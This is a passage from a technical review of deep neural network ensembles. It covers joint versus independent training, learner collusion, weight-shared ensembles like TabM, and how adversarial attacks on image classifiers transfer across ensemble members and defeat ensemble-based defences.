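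One candidate is the factor $1/M$ in the loss. With four branches, it divides the gradient of each branch's loss by four. If the weight decay (the penalty on large weights) keeps its usual coefficient $c$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$ becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\frac{g}{4} + c\,w\Big) = w - \frac{\eta}{4}\big(g + 4c\,w\big)$$

This is the same as training with a quarter of the learning rate and four times the weight decay, which might suit these networks better. Webb and colleagues used the same factor in their independent training and reached 17.8% with the same architecture. But the run that averaged the branches' losses also used it and only reached 18.21%, even though its loss was mathematically identical to that of the best run. Neither paper tested this explanation by varying the learning rate and weight decay.

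### Small members gain and large members lose

Webb and colleagues trained DenseNet ensembles of three kinds on CIFAR-100, with fewer members where the members were larger. Their error rates depended strongly on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | 4 large members | 8 medium members | 16 small members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | **17.8%** | **19.9%** | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 20.0% | **23.5%** |
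| 0.9 | 20.3% | 22.4% | 25.9% |
| 1 (fully joint) | 22.1% | 25.7% | 29.6% |

Fully joint training gave the highest error in every column. But moderate coupling helped the smallest of these networks, and it helped much smaller networks far more.

To test that extreme, Webb and colleagues divided about 815,000 parameters among 256 networks with four hidden units each. They trained the networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Independent training gave an error of 16.3%, and training with $\lambda = 0.95$ reduced it to 10.3%. Fully joint training gave a slightly higher error than $\lambda = 0.95$. A single network with 1,024 hidden units and the same number of parameters had an error of 10.2%.

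The theory of bias and variance can explain this. A network with four hidden units is too simple for the task, and averaging can't remove the bias it shares with 255 others like it. Joint training lets each small network contribute part of a solution that none could represent alone. A large network can already fit the training data on its own, so it has much less to gain. With 16 networks of 64 hidden units each, the choice of $\lambda$ made almost no difference.

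A series of convolutional ensembles on CIFAR-100 covered the range between tiny and large members, with 16 members per ensemble and 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters per member. The best value of $\lambda$ moved steadily away from 1 as the members grew, and for the largest it was clearly between the two extremes. Parameter count alone does not determine the best value, since the large DenseNets did best with purely independent training despite having only about 800,000 parameters each. How well a member can fit the data on its own is probably a better guide.

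### How one member comes to dominate

In the fully joint DenseNet ensembles, one member performed well on its own and all the others performed badly. Webb and colleagues call this effect model dominance. They did not see it among the 256 tiny networks.

They trace it to the geometric mean that results from averaging logits. One very confident member can push the combined probability of the correct class, $\bar q_y$, close to 1 even if the others contribute little. Every member receives the same gradient, so all of them stop learning at that point. Once $\bar q_y$ reaches 0.99, the gradient on each member's logit for the correct class is $0.01/M$, even for a member that is still guessing at random, whose gradient would be close to $1/M$ under independent training. In an ensemble of ten convolutional networks, only one developed strong filters in its first layer, and the others stayed close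 to their random starting weights.

The results of Dutt and colleagues show the same pattern. Their four branches trained on averaged logits had a mean individual error of 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points, so some branches must have been far better than others. These figures also imply that the best branch had an error of at least about 29%. The ensemble's error was 22.55%, lower than any single branch's, so the weaker branches still helped.

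Dominance appears early in training. In experiments by Webb and colleagues, the member with the lowest error after the third pass through the data always went on to dominate. If one member is already far ahead after a few passes, a developer could therefore stop the joint run and train the members independently.

Joint training also leaves the members dependent on one another. When Webb and colleagues removed random members of the 256-network ensemble at test time, the accuracy of the fully joint version fell quickly. The independently trained version tolerated removal well but started from a much lower accuracy. Setting $\lambda = 0.99$, which puts a hundredth of the weight on the members' own losses, was enough to make each member useful by itself. That ensemble was as accurate as the fully joint one, and it kept that accuracy with more than half of its networks missing.

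### The failure on ImageNet

Jeffares and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained eight architectures from scratch and averaged the members' probabilities instead of their logits. Independent training performed better than joint training with all eight architectures.

| Architecture | Members | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, joint |
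|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (1×) | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (0.5×) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

These results suggest that joint training can hurt more than just oversized members. SqueezeNet lost 13.6 points, more than any other architecture, even though it is a very compact network and ImageNet is a hard task for it. Part of the reason may be that Webb and colleagues averaged logits.

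Lee and colleagues found in 2015 that joint training failed, and attributed this to all members receiving identical gradients. Jeffares and colleagues object that the gradients are identical only when the members' logits are averaged, yet joint training also fails when their probabilities are averaged. Identical gradients would also still lead towards a lower loss for the ensemble, so they can't be the whole explanation.

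With averaged probabilities, the gradient on member $i$'s logit for the correct class has the size

$$\frac{q_{i,y}\,(1-q_{i,y})}{\sum_{j} q_{j,y}}$$

This expression suggests that weak members may also fall behind because joint training corrects them too little. Suppose one of two members gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. The gradient is 0.099 for the good member and 0.011 for the bad one. Independent training would give them gradients of 0.05 and 0.495, so joint training weakens the correction of the bad member by a factor of 45. No one has tested whether this effect caused the losses on ImageNet, and Jeffares and colleagues propose a different explanation.

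### Learner collusion

"Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion" argues that joint training fails because it allows members to move their predictions in opposite directions without changing the average. The paper calls this learner collusion, although the networks do nothing deliberate.

Squared error gives the simplest example. The target is 10, and two members both predict 9. One prediction then shifts by +5 and the other by −5:

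| | Predictions | Ensemble | Average member loss | Diversity | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 and 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After | 14 and 4 | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 |

Diversity has risen from 0 to 25, but the members' average loss has risen by the same amount, so the ensemble's error is unchanged and the joint loss stays at 1. Joint training therefore neither penalizes nor rewards such shifts. Independent training would penalize them heavily, since its loss would rise from 1 to 26.

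At intermediate values of $\lambda$, the shifts add $(1-\lambda) \times 25$ to the loss, which is 12.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 2.5 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.99. Webb and colleagues derived a related result for the curvature of the loss around its minimum. In directions where the members' changes cancel, the curvature is $1-\lambda$ times that in the direction where all members move together. At $\lambda = 1$ the loss is flat in those directions, so training does not bring the members back once they have drifted apart.

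Jeffares and colleagues also showed that, for squared error, training with the mixed loss is equivalent to training each member separately on a displaced target. The displacement is $\alpha$ times the ensemble's error, in the direction that would correct it, where

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2}$$

At $\lambda = 0.75$, $\alpha$ is 1, so if the target is 10 and the ensemble predicts 9, each member trains towards 11. At $\lambda = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 9 and each member trains towards 19. The gap between this value and the target grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

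### Evidence for the cancelling shifts

To check whether training produces such shifts, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on tabular regression tasks, such as predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. They used eleven values of $\lambda$ and ran three tests.

Diversity on new data stayed low for most values of $\lambda$, then rose abruptly near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. In those cases, the members' predictions were much further from their average than that average was from the truth.

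Next, they removed constant offsets by calculating how far each member's predictions lay above or below the ensemble's on average, and subtracting that amount from all of the member's predictions. This leaves the ensemble's output unchanged. At $\lambda = 1$, removing the offsets typically eliminated about half of the diversity, which means that much of the disagreement consisted of shifts that were the same for every example.

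The last test deleted 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random. If the members' errors cancel, deleting some members should leave some of the remaining errors uncancelled. The ensemble's error rose sharply near $\lambda = 1$ and barely changed elsewhere, much as Webb and colleagues had found with tiny networks.

The tests provide good evidence that cancelling shifts occur, but it is harder to show that they cause the poor accuracy. On one dataset about Facebook posts, diversity increased enormously but the ensemble's error on new data hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to a single input feature that held almost all the useful information, so that real diversity could not reduce the error.

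The evidence is less direct for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between their loss on new images and on training images. Diversity also rose early in joint training, before the members' own losses had fallen much. These results are consistent with collusion, but they do not rule out other causes of overfitting.

Jeffares and colleagues tried to stop members from cancelling each other's shifts by leaving random members out of each batch during joint training, so that no member had a fixed partner. Diversity fell as they had hoped, but the ensemble did not become more accurate. Each member trained on fewer batches and was individually weaker, which offset any benefit.

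Abe concluded in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* (2022) that encouraging diversity during training, whether through joint training or another method, almost always makes ensembles of deep networks worse. Abe recommends more accurate members, even if they are less diverse. This doesn't contradict the language-model experiments in which overfitted members formed a better ensemble, because those members' diversity was a by-product of longer training and a weaker weight penalty, and their loss did not reward disagreement.

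### Separate training with joint tuning

Members can also keep their own losses while the developer chooses the training settings to suit the ensemble. Developers usually find the best settings for one network and reuse them for all members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, measured how much this hurts the ensemble's performance. They tuned ensembles of four or eight members on images, graphs, tables and news texts, and averaged the members' probabilities.

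Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out validation data stops improving, gave the most consistent benefit. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each member when its own validation loss stalled with stopping all members together when the ensemble's loss stalled. Stopping them together gave lower error and loss on all four tasks. The members then trained past the point that was best for each of them, so their own losses generally got worse while the ensemble's improved.

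More diversity does not fully explain this gain. Compared with individual stopping, joint stopping increased diversity in the text ensemble, reduced it in the tabular one, and left it roughly unchanged in the other two.

Weight decay had a smaller effect. On three of the four tasks, the best setting for the ensemble was weaker than the best one for a single network. Using the ensemble's best setting reduced the error from 19.22% to 18.47% on graphs and from 3.31% to 3.16% on tables. On CIFAR-10 the error was about the same (4.09% and 4.12%), but the predicted probabilities became more reliable. Finding this setting takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train a whole ensemble for every candidate value. Joint early stopping adds almost no computation if the members train in parallel.

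Settings chosen for one network don't always suit an ensemble. For example, on CIFAR-10, choosing a separate temperature (the constant that divides the logits) for each network made the networks' confidence more accurate but the ensemble's less accurate. Averaging probability distributions usually lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. A single temperature chosen for the ensemble worked better on three tasks, although it could make calibration worse on graphs.

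Joint tuning needs validation data that no member has trained on, which leaves less for training. As a compromise, Fredsgaard and Schmidt gave each member a validation set and had it share half with one neighbour and half with another. They could then check the members in pairs, and every example still helped to train at least half of the members. This arrangement was useful for the graph and tabular tasks when the validation sets were large. In most other cases, a small common validation set was simpler and at least as good.

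### Many members inside one network

Members can also share weights. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, applied this idea to tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers and categories. Their model contains 32 simple networks, or submodels, that use mostly the same weights. It adapts an older method called BatchEnsemble, which gives submodel $i$ the weight matrix

$$W_i = W \odot \big(s_i r_i^{\top}\big)$$

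All submodels share $W$. Each submodel $i$ has its own constant terms and its own vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each further submodel adds 1,536 numbers to the roughly 263,000 already there, so the numbers specific to the 32 submodels total less than a fifth of the original layer's size.

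TabM trains on the average of the submodels' losses rather than the loss of their average prediction. Its loss is the earlier mixture with $\lambda = 0$. The submodels still influence each other, because each one's loss contributes to the gradient of the shared matrix. But if two submodels shift their predictions by +5 and −5, the loss penalizes each shift in full, even though the shifts cancel in the average prediction.

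Gorishniy and colleagues built the model in stages and compared the versions on 46 datasets. They started with 32 separately trained networks. Training the same 32 networks in parallel, still without shared weights, improved the results significantly. This change let them decide when to stop training and which settings to use by the ensemble's performance, which fits what Fredsgaard and Schmidt later found. Sharing most of the weights improved the results again. Gorishniy and colleagues believe that sharing acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting.

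Surprisingly few parameters are enough to distinguish the submodels. Keeping only the vector that rescales the first layer's inputs worked slightly better than giving each layer its own randomly initialised vectors. Removing only that first vector made the model worse. The final version keeps all the vectors but initialises all but the first to 1, so the later layers start out identical across submodels and diverge during training only if that helps.

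Even the best of TabM's 32 submodels was no better on its own than an ordinary network of the same shape, and the submodels appeared overfitted when judged individually. Their average nevertheless generalised much better than the ordinary network. This resembles the result of learner collusion, but TabM's loss discourages shifts that cancel out in the average, and the ensemble still performs well with fewer members. When Gorishniy and colleagues selected a subset for each dataset, on average about 9 of the 32 submodels, performance fell only slightly. This was a gentler test than random deletion because they chose submodels that worked well together.

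Performance eventually declined as the number of submodels sharing the same weights grew, though wider or deeper networks could accommodate more of them. One set of weights can probably support only a limited number of different solutions.

### When joint training beats a single network

Ensembles trained fully jointly have tended to be less accurate than a single network of the same total size. On CIFAR-100, the four jointly trained branches of Dutt and colleagues had an error of 22.55%, compared with 20.0% for one large DenseNet. On Fashion-MNIST, the 256 tiny networks were almost as accurate as the single large network. They did outperform the same networks trained independently, so joint training is worthwhile mainly where the members have to be tiny, for example in a device that must sometimes save power by running only some of them.

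Partial coupling can do better than one large network. The four large DenseNets of Webb and colleagues had an error of 18.8% at $\lambda = 0.5$, compared with the 20.0% that Dutt and colleagues measured for a single network of that size. Independent training did better still, at 17.8%. The sixteen small DenseNets did best at $\lambda = 0.5$, better than with independent training, but their error of 23.5% was higher than the 20.8% that Dutt and colleagues measured for one DenseNet with slightly fewer parameters in total. Jeffares and colleagues also found the lowest loss at intermediate values of $\lambda$ for some ensembles of plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but they did not compare these ensembles with a single larger network.

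Dividing a fixed number of parameters among more members eventually raises the error, even without a joint loss. Dutt and colleagues split about 800,000 parameters into branches and trained them on averaged log-probabilities, which amounts to independent training. Three branches reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 22.87% to 21.10%, but eight branches raised it above 24%.

On tabular data, TabM improves more clearly on a single network of similar size. On a weather dataset with 13 million rows, a version of TabM with a richer encoding of the inputs had a root-mean-square error of 1.409, compared with 1.484 for a plain network and 1.423 for XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees. The richer encoding may account for part of that difference. Training took 1.3 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the plain network and 10 minutes for XGBoost.

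## How an attack on a whole ensemble works, and why members share weaknesses

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights make partly different mistakes on ordinary images, and averaging cancels many of them. But an attacker can search for an image that the ensemble as a whole gets wrong. If the ensemble averages logits or probabilities, its output is a differentiable function of the pixels, so a white-box attacker can run PGD on it just as on a single network.

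### Following the combined loss

At each step, the attacker passes the current image through all $M$ members, combines their outputs, and computes the gradient of the combined prediction's loss with respect to the pixels. A step costs $M$ times as much as a step against one member but needs no new method. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log \bar q_y\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\nabla_x\big(-\log q_{i,y}\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{q_{i,y}}{\sum_j q_{j,y}}$$

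The weights $w_i$ add up to one and are largest for members that still give the correct class a high probability, so the attack mainly targets members it hasn't yet fooled.

One shortcut is to average the gradients of the members' own losses, which replaces every $w_i$ with $1/M$. This can waste much of the perturbation on members that are already wrong, which makes the ensemble look more robust than it is. Suppose one of two members gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.99. The gradient of a member's loss with respect to its correct-class logit has size $1 - q_{i,y}$, which is 0.99 for the first member and 0.01 for the second. With equal weights, the first member therefore contributes 99 times as much to the step as the second, even though the first is already fooled. With the correct weights, both contribute equally.

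The attack also needs several steps. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked averages of four ImageNet networks. An iterative search fooled every member on all 100 test images. A single gradient step of about the same size left individual members with up to 17% accuracy.

### A bound on the worst-case loss

For a convex loss, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. This rule, known as Jensen's inequality, holds at every altered input $x+\delta$, including the one that is worst for the ensemble. Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, use it to limit the ensemble's loss under attack. With $\bar f$ for the ensemble and $f_i$ for its members,

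$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\bar f(x+\delta), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(f_i(x+\delta), y\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_i(x+\delta_i), y\big)$$

The gap between the left and middle expressions comes from the members' disagreement on the altered image, as it does on clean data. The gap between the middle and right expressions exists only under attack, because in the right expression the attacker may choose a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each member, while a real attack on the ensemble has to use one perturbation for all of them. If the members share the same worst perturbation and respond to it identically, both gaps vanish and the ensemble gains nothing.

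The bound concerns loss, although Saligrama and Leclerc call the quantity "accuracy" in their derivation. An ensemble can satisfy it and still get fewer labels right than its average member. Define a member's margin as its logit for the correct class minus its highest other logit, so that a negative margin means a wrong label. Suppose there are two classes, the ensemble averages logits, and the same perturbation is worst for three members:

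| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin under attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4.02 | 1.31 |
| Label | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The members' average loss is 1.66, so the ensemble's loss of 1.31 is within the bound. But two of the three members withstand the attack and the ensemble doesn't, because one fragile member pulls the average output below zero. The bound compares the ensemble with the average member, so a developer who knew which member was most robust would do better to use it alone.

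The bound also does not guarantee any robustness in absolute terms. If every member has a very large loss under attack, the ensemble may too.

### How much the gradients cancel

A linear approximation shows how much an ensemble gains when its members do not share a worst perturbation. Suppose each member's margin changes linearly with the perturbation, every margin gradient $g_i$ has length 1, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$. The best attack on a single member moves against its gradient and lowers its margin by $\varepsilon$. An attack on the ensemble moves against the average gradient and lowers the average margin by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the average gradient.

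Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between any two members' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared length of the average gradient is

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} g_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_{i} \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} g_i\cdot g_j\Big) = \frac{M + M(M-1)\rho}{M^2} = \frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}$$

The attack on the ensemble is therefore weaker than the attack on one member by the factor

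$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

The expression under the root also gives the variance of an average of correlated errors. If the ensemble starts with the same margin as a single member, the attacker needs a perturbation $1/s$ times as large to fool the ensemble as to fool that member.

| Cosine $\rho$ | $s$ with 8 members | Perturbation needed with 8 members | $s$ with very many members |
|---|---|---|---|
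| 0 | 0.35 | 2.83 times | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 2.17 times | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 times | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.05 times | 0.95 |

As the ensemble grows, $s$ approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$. At a cosine of 0.5, eight members provide most of the benefit possible from adding members. If the cosine falls to $-1/(M-1)$, the gradients cancel and $s$ is zero. In that case, a real attack depends on how the gradients vary as the image changes, which a linear model leaves out.

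Moving against the average gradient also lowers each member's margin by $s\varepsilon$, so the members all fail together and a majority vote gives no protection. A vote is easier to attack than the average because, with eight members and two classes, the attacker needs only five wrong votes and can ignore the gradients of the other three members. If the gradients are at right angles, fooling five members takes $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ times the perturbation needed to fool one, compared with 2.83 times for the average.

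The same approximation describes how attacks transfer between models. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) compared how much a target model's loss increases under an attack made against a substitute model and under one made directly against the target. For small $\ell_2$ perturbations, the ratio of the two increases is the cosine between the models' gradients. If the cosine between two members' gradients is 0.5, an attack on one raises the other's loss half as much as a direct attack would.

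An attack on one member lowers the average margin of the whole ensemble by $s^2\varepsilon$, which is never more than the $s\varepsilon$ of the combined attack. For eight members at a cosine of 0.5, $s^2$ is 0.56 and $s$ is 0.75. So if attacking one member hurts the ensemble more than attacking all members together, the combined attack has probably gone wrong.

In practice, gradients differ in length, and members with longer gradients have more weight in the average. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the relevant length is the sum of the absolute gradient values, so the cosine no longer gives the exact factor. But the factor is about the same if the gradient values behave roughly like correlated normal random numbers.

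### Why a threefold gain is not enough

Undefended networks fail at such small perturbations that forcing an attacker to use one almost three times as large hardly helps. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.11, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Eight members with gradients at right angles would raise this to about 0.31, but only to 0.15 if the cosine between their gradients were 0.5.

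A typical test budget is a perturbation of size 0.5. An ensemble would need 21 members with gradients at right angles before the average perturbation needed to fool it reached that size, and a smaller one would still be enough for many images.

Accuracy falls very steeply over this range. Saligrama and Leclerc attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets:

| $\ell_2$ budget | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
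|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.64% | 13.5% | 2.57% | 0.44% |

According to the linear model, an ensemble of eight such networks whose gradients have a cosine of 0.5 with one another would do about as well at a budget of 0.5 as one network does at 0.375, where accuracy is below 3%. If the gradients were at right angles, the equivalent budget would be 0.18, where a single network's accuracy is probably still low. By comparison, one adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 68.73% accuracy at the full budget of 0.5.

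Adversarial training helps so much more than averaging because it changes how sensitive each network is, whereas averaging relies on the sensitivities of different networks cancelling out. Demontis and colleagues derive that the damage from any small attack is at most the attack's budget times the size of the target's gradient. They tested this on handwritten eights and nines with linear classifiers, kernel methods and small neural networks, training a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. The strongly regularised versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. The difference was statistically significant for all five kinds of model they could attack directly.

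### How often attacks transfer

The cosine between members' gradients is one measure of shared weakness. A more direct measure is how often an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Early measurements of this rate varied widely, depending mainly on the models and the size of the perturbation.

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six handwritten-digit classifiers and tested them on the others. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, with the highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in their weight penalty. Between two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, the error rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. These rates are low, but random noise with a larger average size caused no errors in either network.

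Their attack looked for the smallest change that would fool the first network, so the altered image was only just across that network's decision boundary. A second network with a slightly different boundary can therefore still classify the image correctly. Demontis and colleagues recommend using all of the allowed change to make the first network as confident as possible in its mistake, because such examples transfer better.

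The effect of size is very clear in the ImageNet experiments of Liu and colleagues. They used ResNets of three depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale:

| How the image was altered | Distortion | Share of images that fool another network |
|---|---|---|
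| Attack on one network, small change | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |
| Attack on one network, large change | 22.5–23.8 | 61–95% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 14–33% |
| Attack on four networks, tested on the fifth | 17.2–17.8 | 94–100% |

The high transfer rates require large changes. Most robustness tests allow a budget of 8 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the distortion to at most 8, and the large single-network attacks were about three times that size. Random noise of that size also causes some of the errors. At small distortions, an adversarial example for one network rarely fools another.

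The attack on four networks transfers better with less distortion. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on any one model's peculiarities. The result matters for an ensemble's security even when the attacker doesn't know the members' weights, because the attacker can train a separate ensemble and use it as a substitute.

Two networks fooled by the same image often give different wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 with a single gradient step and the images fooled two networks, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. In a task with 1,000 classes, an ensemble's vote can therefore stay correct even when an image fools some members, because the wrong votes are split among several labels. Getting networks to agree on a label the attacker chooses is harder. Examples made for one network caused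 another to give the chosen label at most 5% of the time, but examples made for four networks, with about the same distortion, caused a fifth to give it 11% to 46% of the time.

### Why separately trained networks fail together

Adversarial examples often transfer between models, which suggests that they are not accidents of one training run. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the linear behaviour of networks. They argued that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation aligned with its weights works against all of them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates the idea with two logistic regressions, a simple kind of linear classifier, trained on different sets of handwritten threes and sevens. The two learn similar weights and so have similar adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by giving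 a deep network's adversarial examples to two shallow classifiers. The linear account fitted a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all.

The explanation works less well for large networks. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks. Random directions in an image of typical size for these networks have cosines of around 0.003, so the gradients are more alike than random directions but still almost at right angles. At a cosine of 0.02, the linear model predicts that fooling a second network takes a perturbation 50 times as large as fooling the first. In the experiments, attacks about 18 times as large as the small ones were enough for most images.

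The gradient at the original image is evidently a poor predictor of what happens further away. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels around one photograph on a plane through the image, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The boundaries of the correct region were in similar places for all five networks, and all were closer to the image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16 also had a small misclassified hole inside its correct region that the other networks didn't have. An attack that stops in such a hole fools VGG-16 with a tiny change but doesn't transfer, which may be why the small attacks did so badly. One plane around one photograph is weak evidence, but it fits the measured transfer rates.

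Shared weaknesses may also come from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the class. In Saligrama and Leclerc's summary, standard training uses any signal that helps, including these fragile patterns, while adversarial training removes the network's dependence on them.

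A contrived example shows how a pattern can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose a colour image has 3,072 values and belongs to one of two classes. In one class, half of the values are brighter by 1 and the other half darker by 1, and in the other class the pattern is reversed. The rest of the image acts as independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 in each value. The pattern is too faint to see, but a classifier that adds it up over the whole image gets a signal of 3,072 against noise of about 1,109, and is right about 99.7% of the time. An attacker can turn one class's pattern into the other's by shifting every value by 2, which is a quarter of a budget of 8.

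Any network trained on such images can lower its loss by using the pattern, whatever its architecture, starting weights or training sample. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw adversarial examples transfer between networks that shared no training images. It also limits what an ensemble can gain from the multi-view effect that Allen-Zhu and Li described. Random starting weights may lead members to different features, but ordinary training does not steer any of them towards features that are hard to reverse.

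A third line of explanation concerns the number of directions that work. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) summarises it as follows: the more mutually perpendicular attack directions exist around an image, the larger the space of adversarial examples, and the more likely that the spaces of two models overlap. The linear model gives a rough count. If the smallest successful perturbation has length $m$ and the budget is $\varepsilon$, an attacker can find up to

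$$k = \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\Big)^2$$

perpendicular directions that all succeed, because each can share a fraction $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its length with the gradient. With a required change of 0.11 and a budget of 0.5, that is about 20 directions. Doubling the budget quadruples the number, which agrees with the much higher transfer rates at large distortions.

The number of dimensions alone can't explain transfer, though, because two randomly oriented 20-dimensional spaces among 3,072 dimensions would almost certainly meet only at the original image. Something must orient them alike. Fragile features common to the data are a plausible cause, so the geometric and feature-based explanations are compatible.

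Some attacks fail to transfer because they fit the substitute too closely. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised substitutes produced more transferable attacks than weakly regularised ones. They argue that a complex model has an irregular loss, with peaks that shift when the training data change, so an attack that climbs one of these peaks fails on other models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, apply a similar idea to modern image networks. Their attack searches for altered images around which both the loss and its gradient stay stable, and it transferred better than six earlier methods. But they note that attacks without access to the target still succeed much less often than white-box attacks, so models often share weaknesses, but far from all of them.

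### An early claim for ordinary ensembles

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) observed that an attack that fools one network does not always transfer to others trained for the same task. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, they therefore proposed ordinary ensembles as a defence in their own right. Unlike most defences of the time, an ensemble would also improve accuracy on clean data.

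They trained ensembles of ten small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, and averaged the members' probabilities. The members differed in their starting weights alone, or also in their architecture, their bagged training samples, or noise added to the training images. The CIFAR-10 results for three of these ensembles were:

| | Random starts | Bagging | Added noise |
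|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, clean images | 84.5% | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Single network, iterated attack | 11.9% | 12.8% | 30.8% |
| Ensemble, iterated attack on one member | 52.3% | 56.2% | 67.4% |
| Ensemble, iterated attack with averaged gradients | 68.3% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| Ensemble, one-step attack with averaged gradients | 33.0% | 35.7% | 47.1% |

The iterated attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02, about 5/255, and the one-step attack had a budget of 0.03. On MNIST, the iterated attack reduced a single network's accuracy to 9.1%. The ensemble with random starts kept 65.2% accuracy when the attack targeted one member and 88.8% when it used averaged gradients.

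The iterated attack with averaged gradients did less damage than the attack on a single member. Strauss and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that the members' gradients point towards different maxima and interfere with one another. A poor search by the iterated attack is a more likely explanation, because a combined attack should be at least as strong as an attack on one member, and in their one-step tests it was.

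Two details of the attack suggest that it was weaker than it could have been. It averaged the gradients of the members' own losses, the shortcut that gives most influence to members already fooled. It also took eight steps of 0.0025 with a budget of 0.02, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all eight steps moved it in the same direction. If two of them went the other way, the pixel got only halfway to the limit. An attack that changed direction between steps, as a combined attack easily may, therefore used less of its budget than one that kept the same direction.

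The comparison with adversarial training is doubtful as well. Strauss and colleagues concluded that a bagged ensemble was more robust than an adversarially trained network. Their adversarially trained network had 17.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack, the same as a single network with ordinary training. It had trained on examples from that attack, so the training apparently didn't work. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks. Their results show that ordinary ensembles resist attacks aimed at one member, but give little evidence about attacks properly aimed at all members.

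### Weak defences under a combined attack

He and colleagues had already run stronger attacks on ensembles designed for defence. They asked whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one, and assumed an attacker who knew every component. Their attack searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would get past all components together. It always found one, so the useful measure is how large the change had to be:

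| Defence | Dataset | No defence | One component | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists and a generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | | 0.18 |

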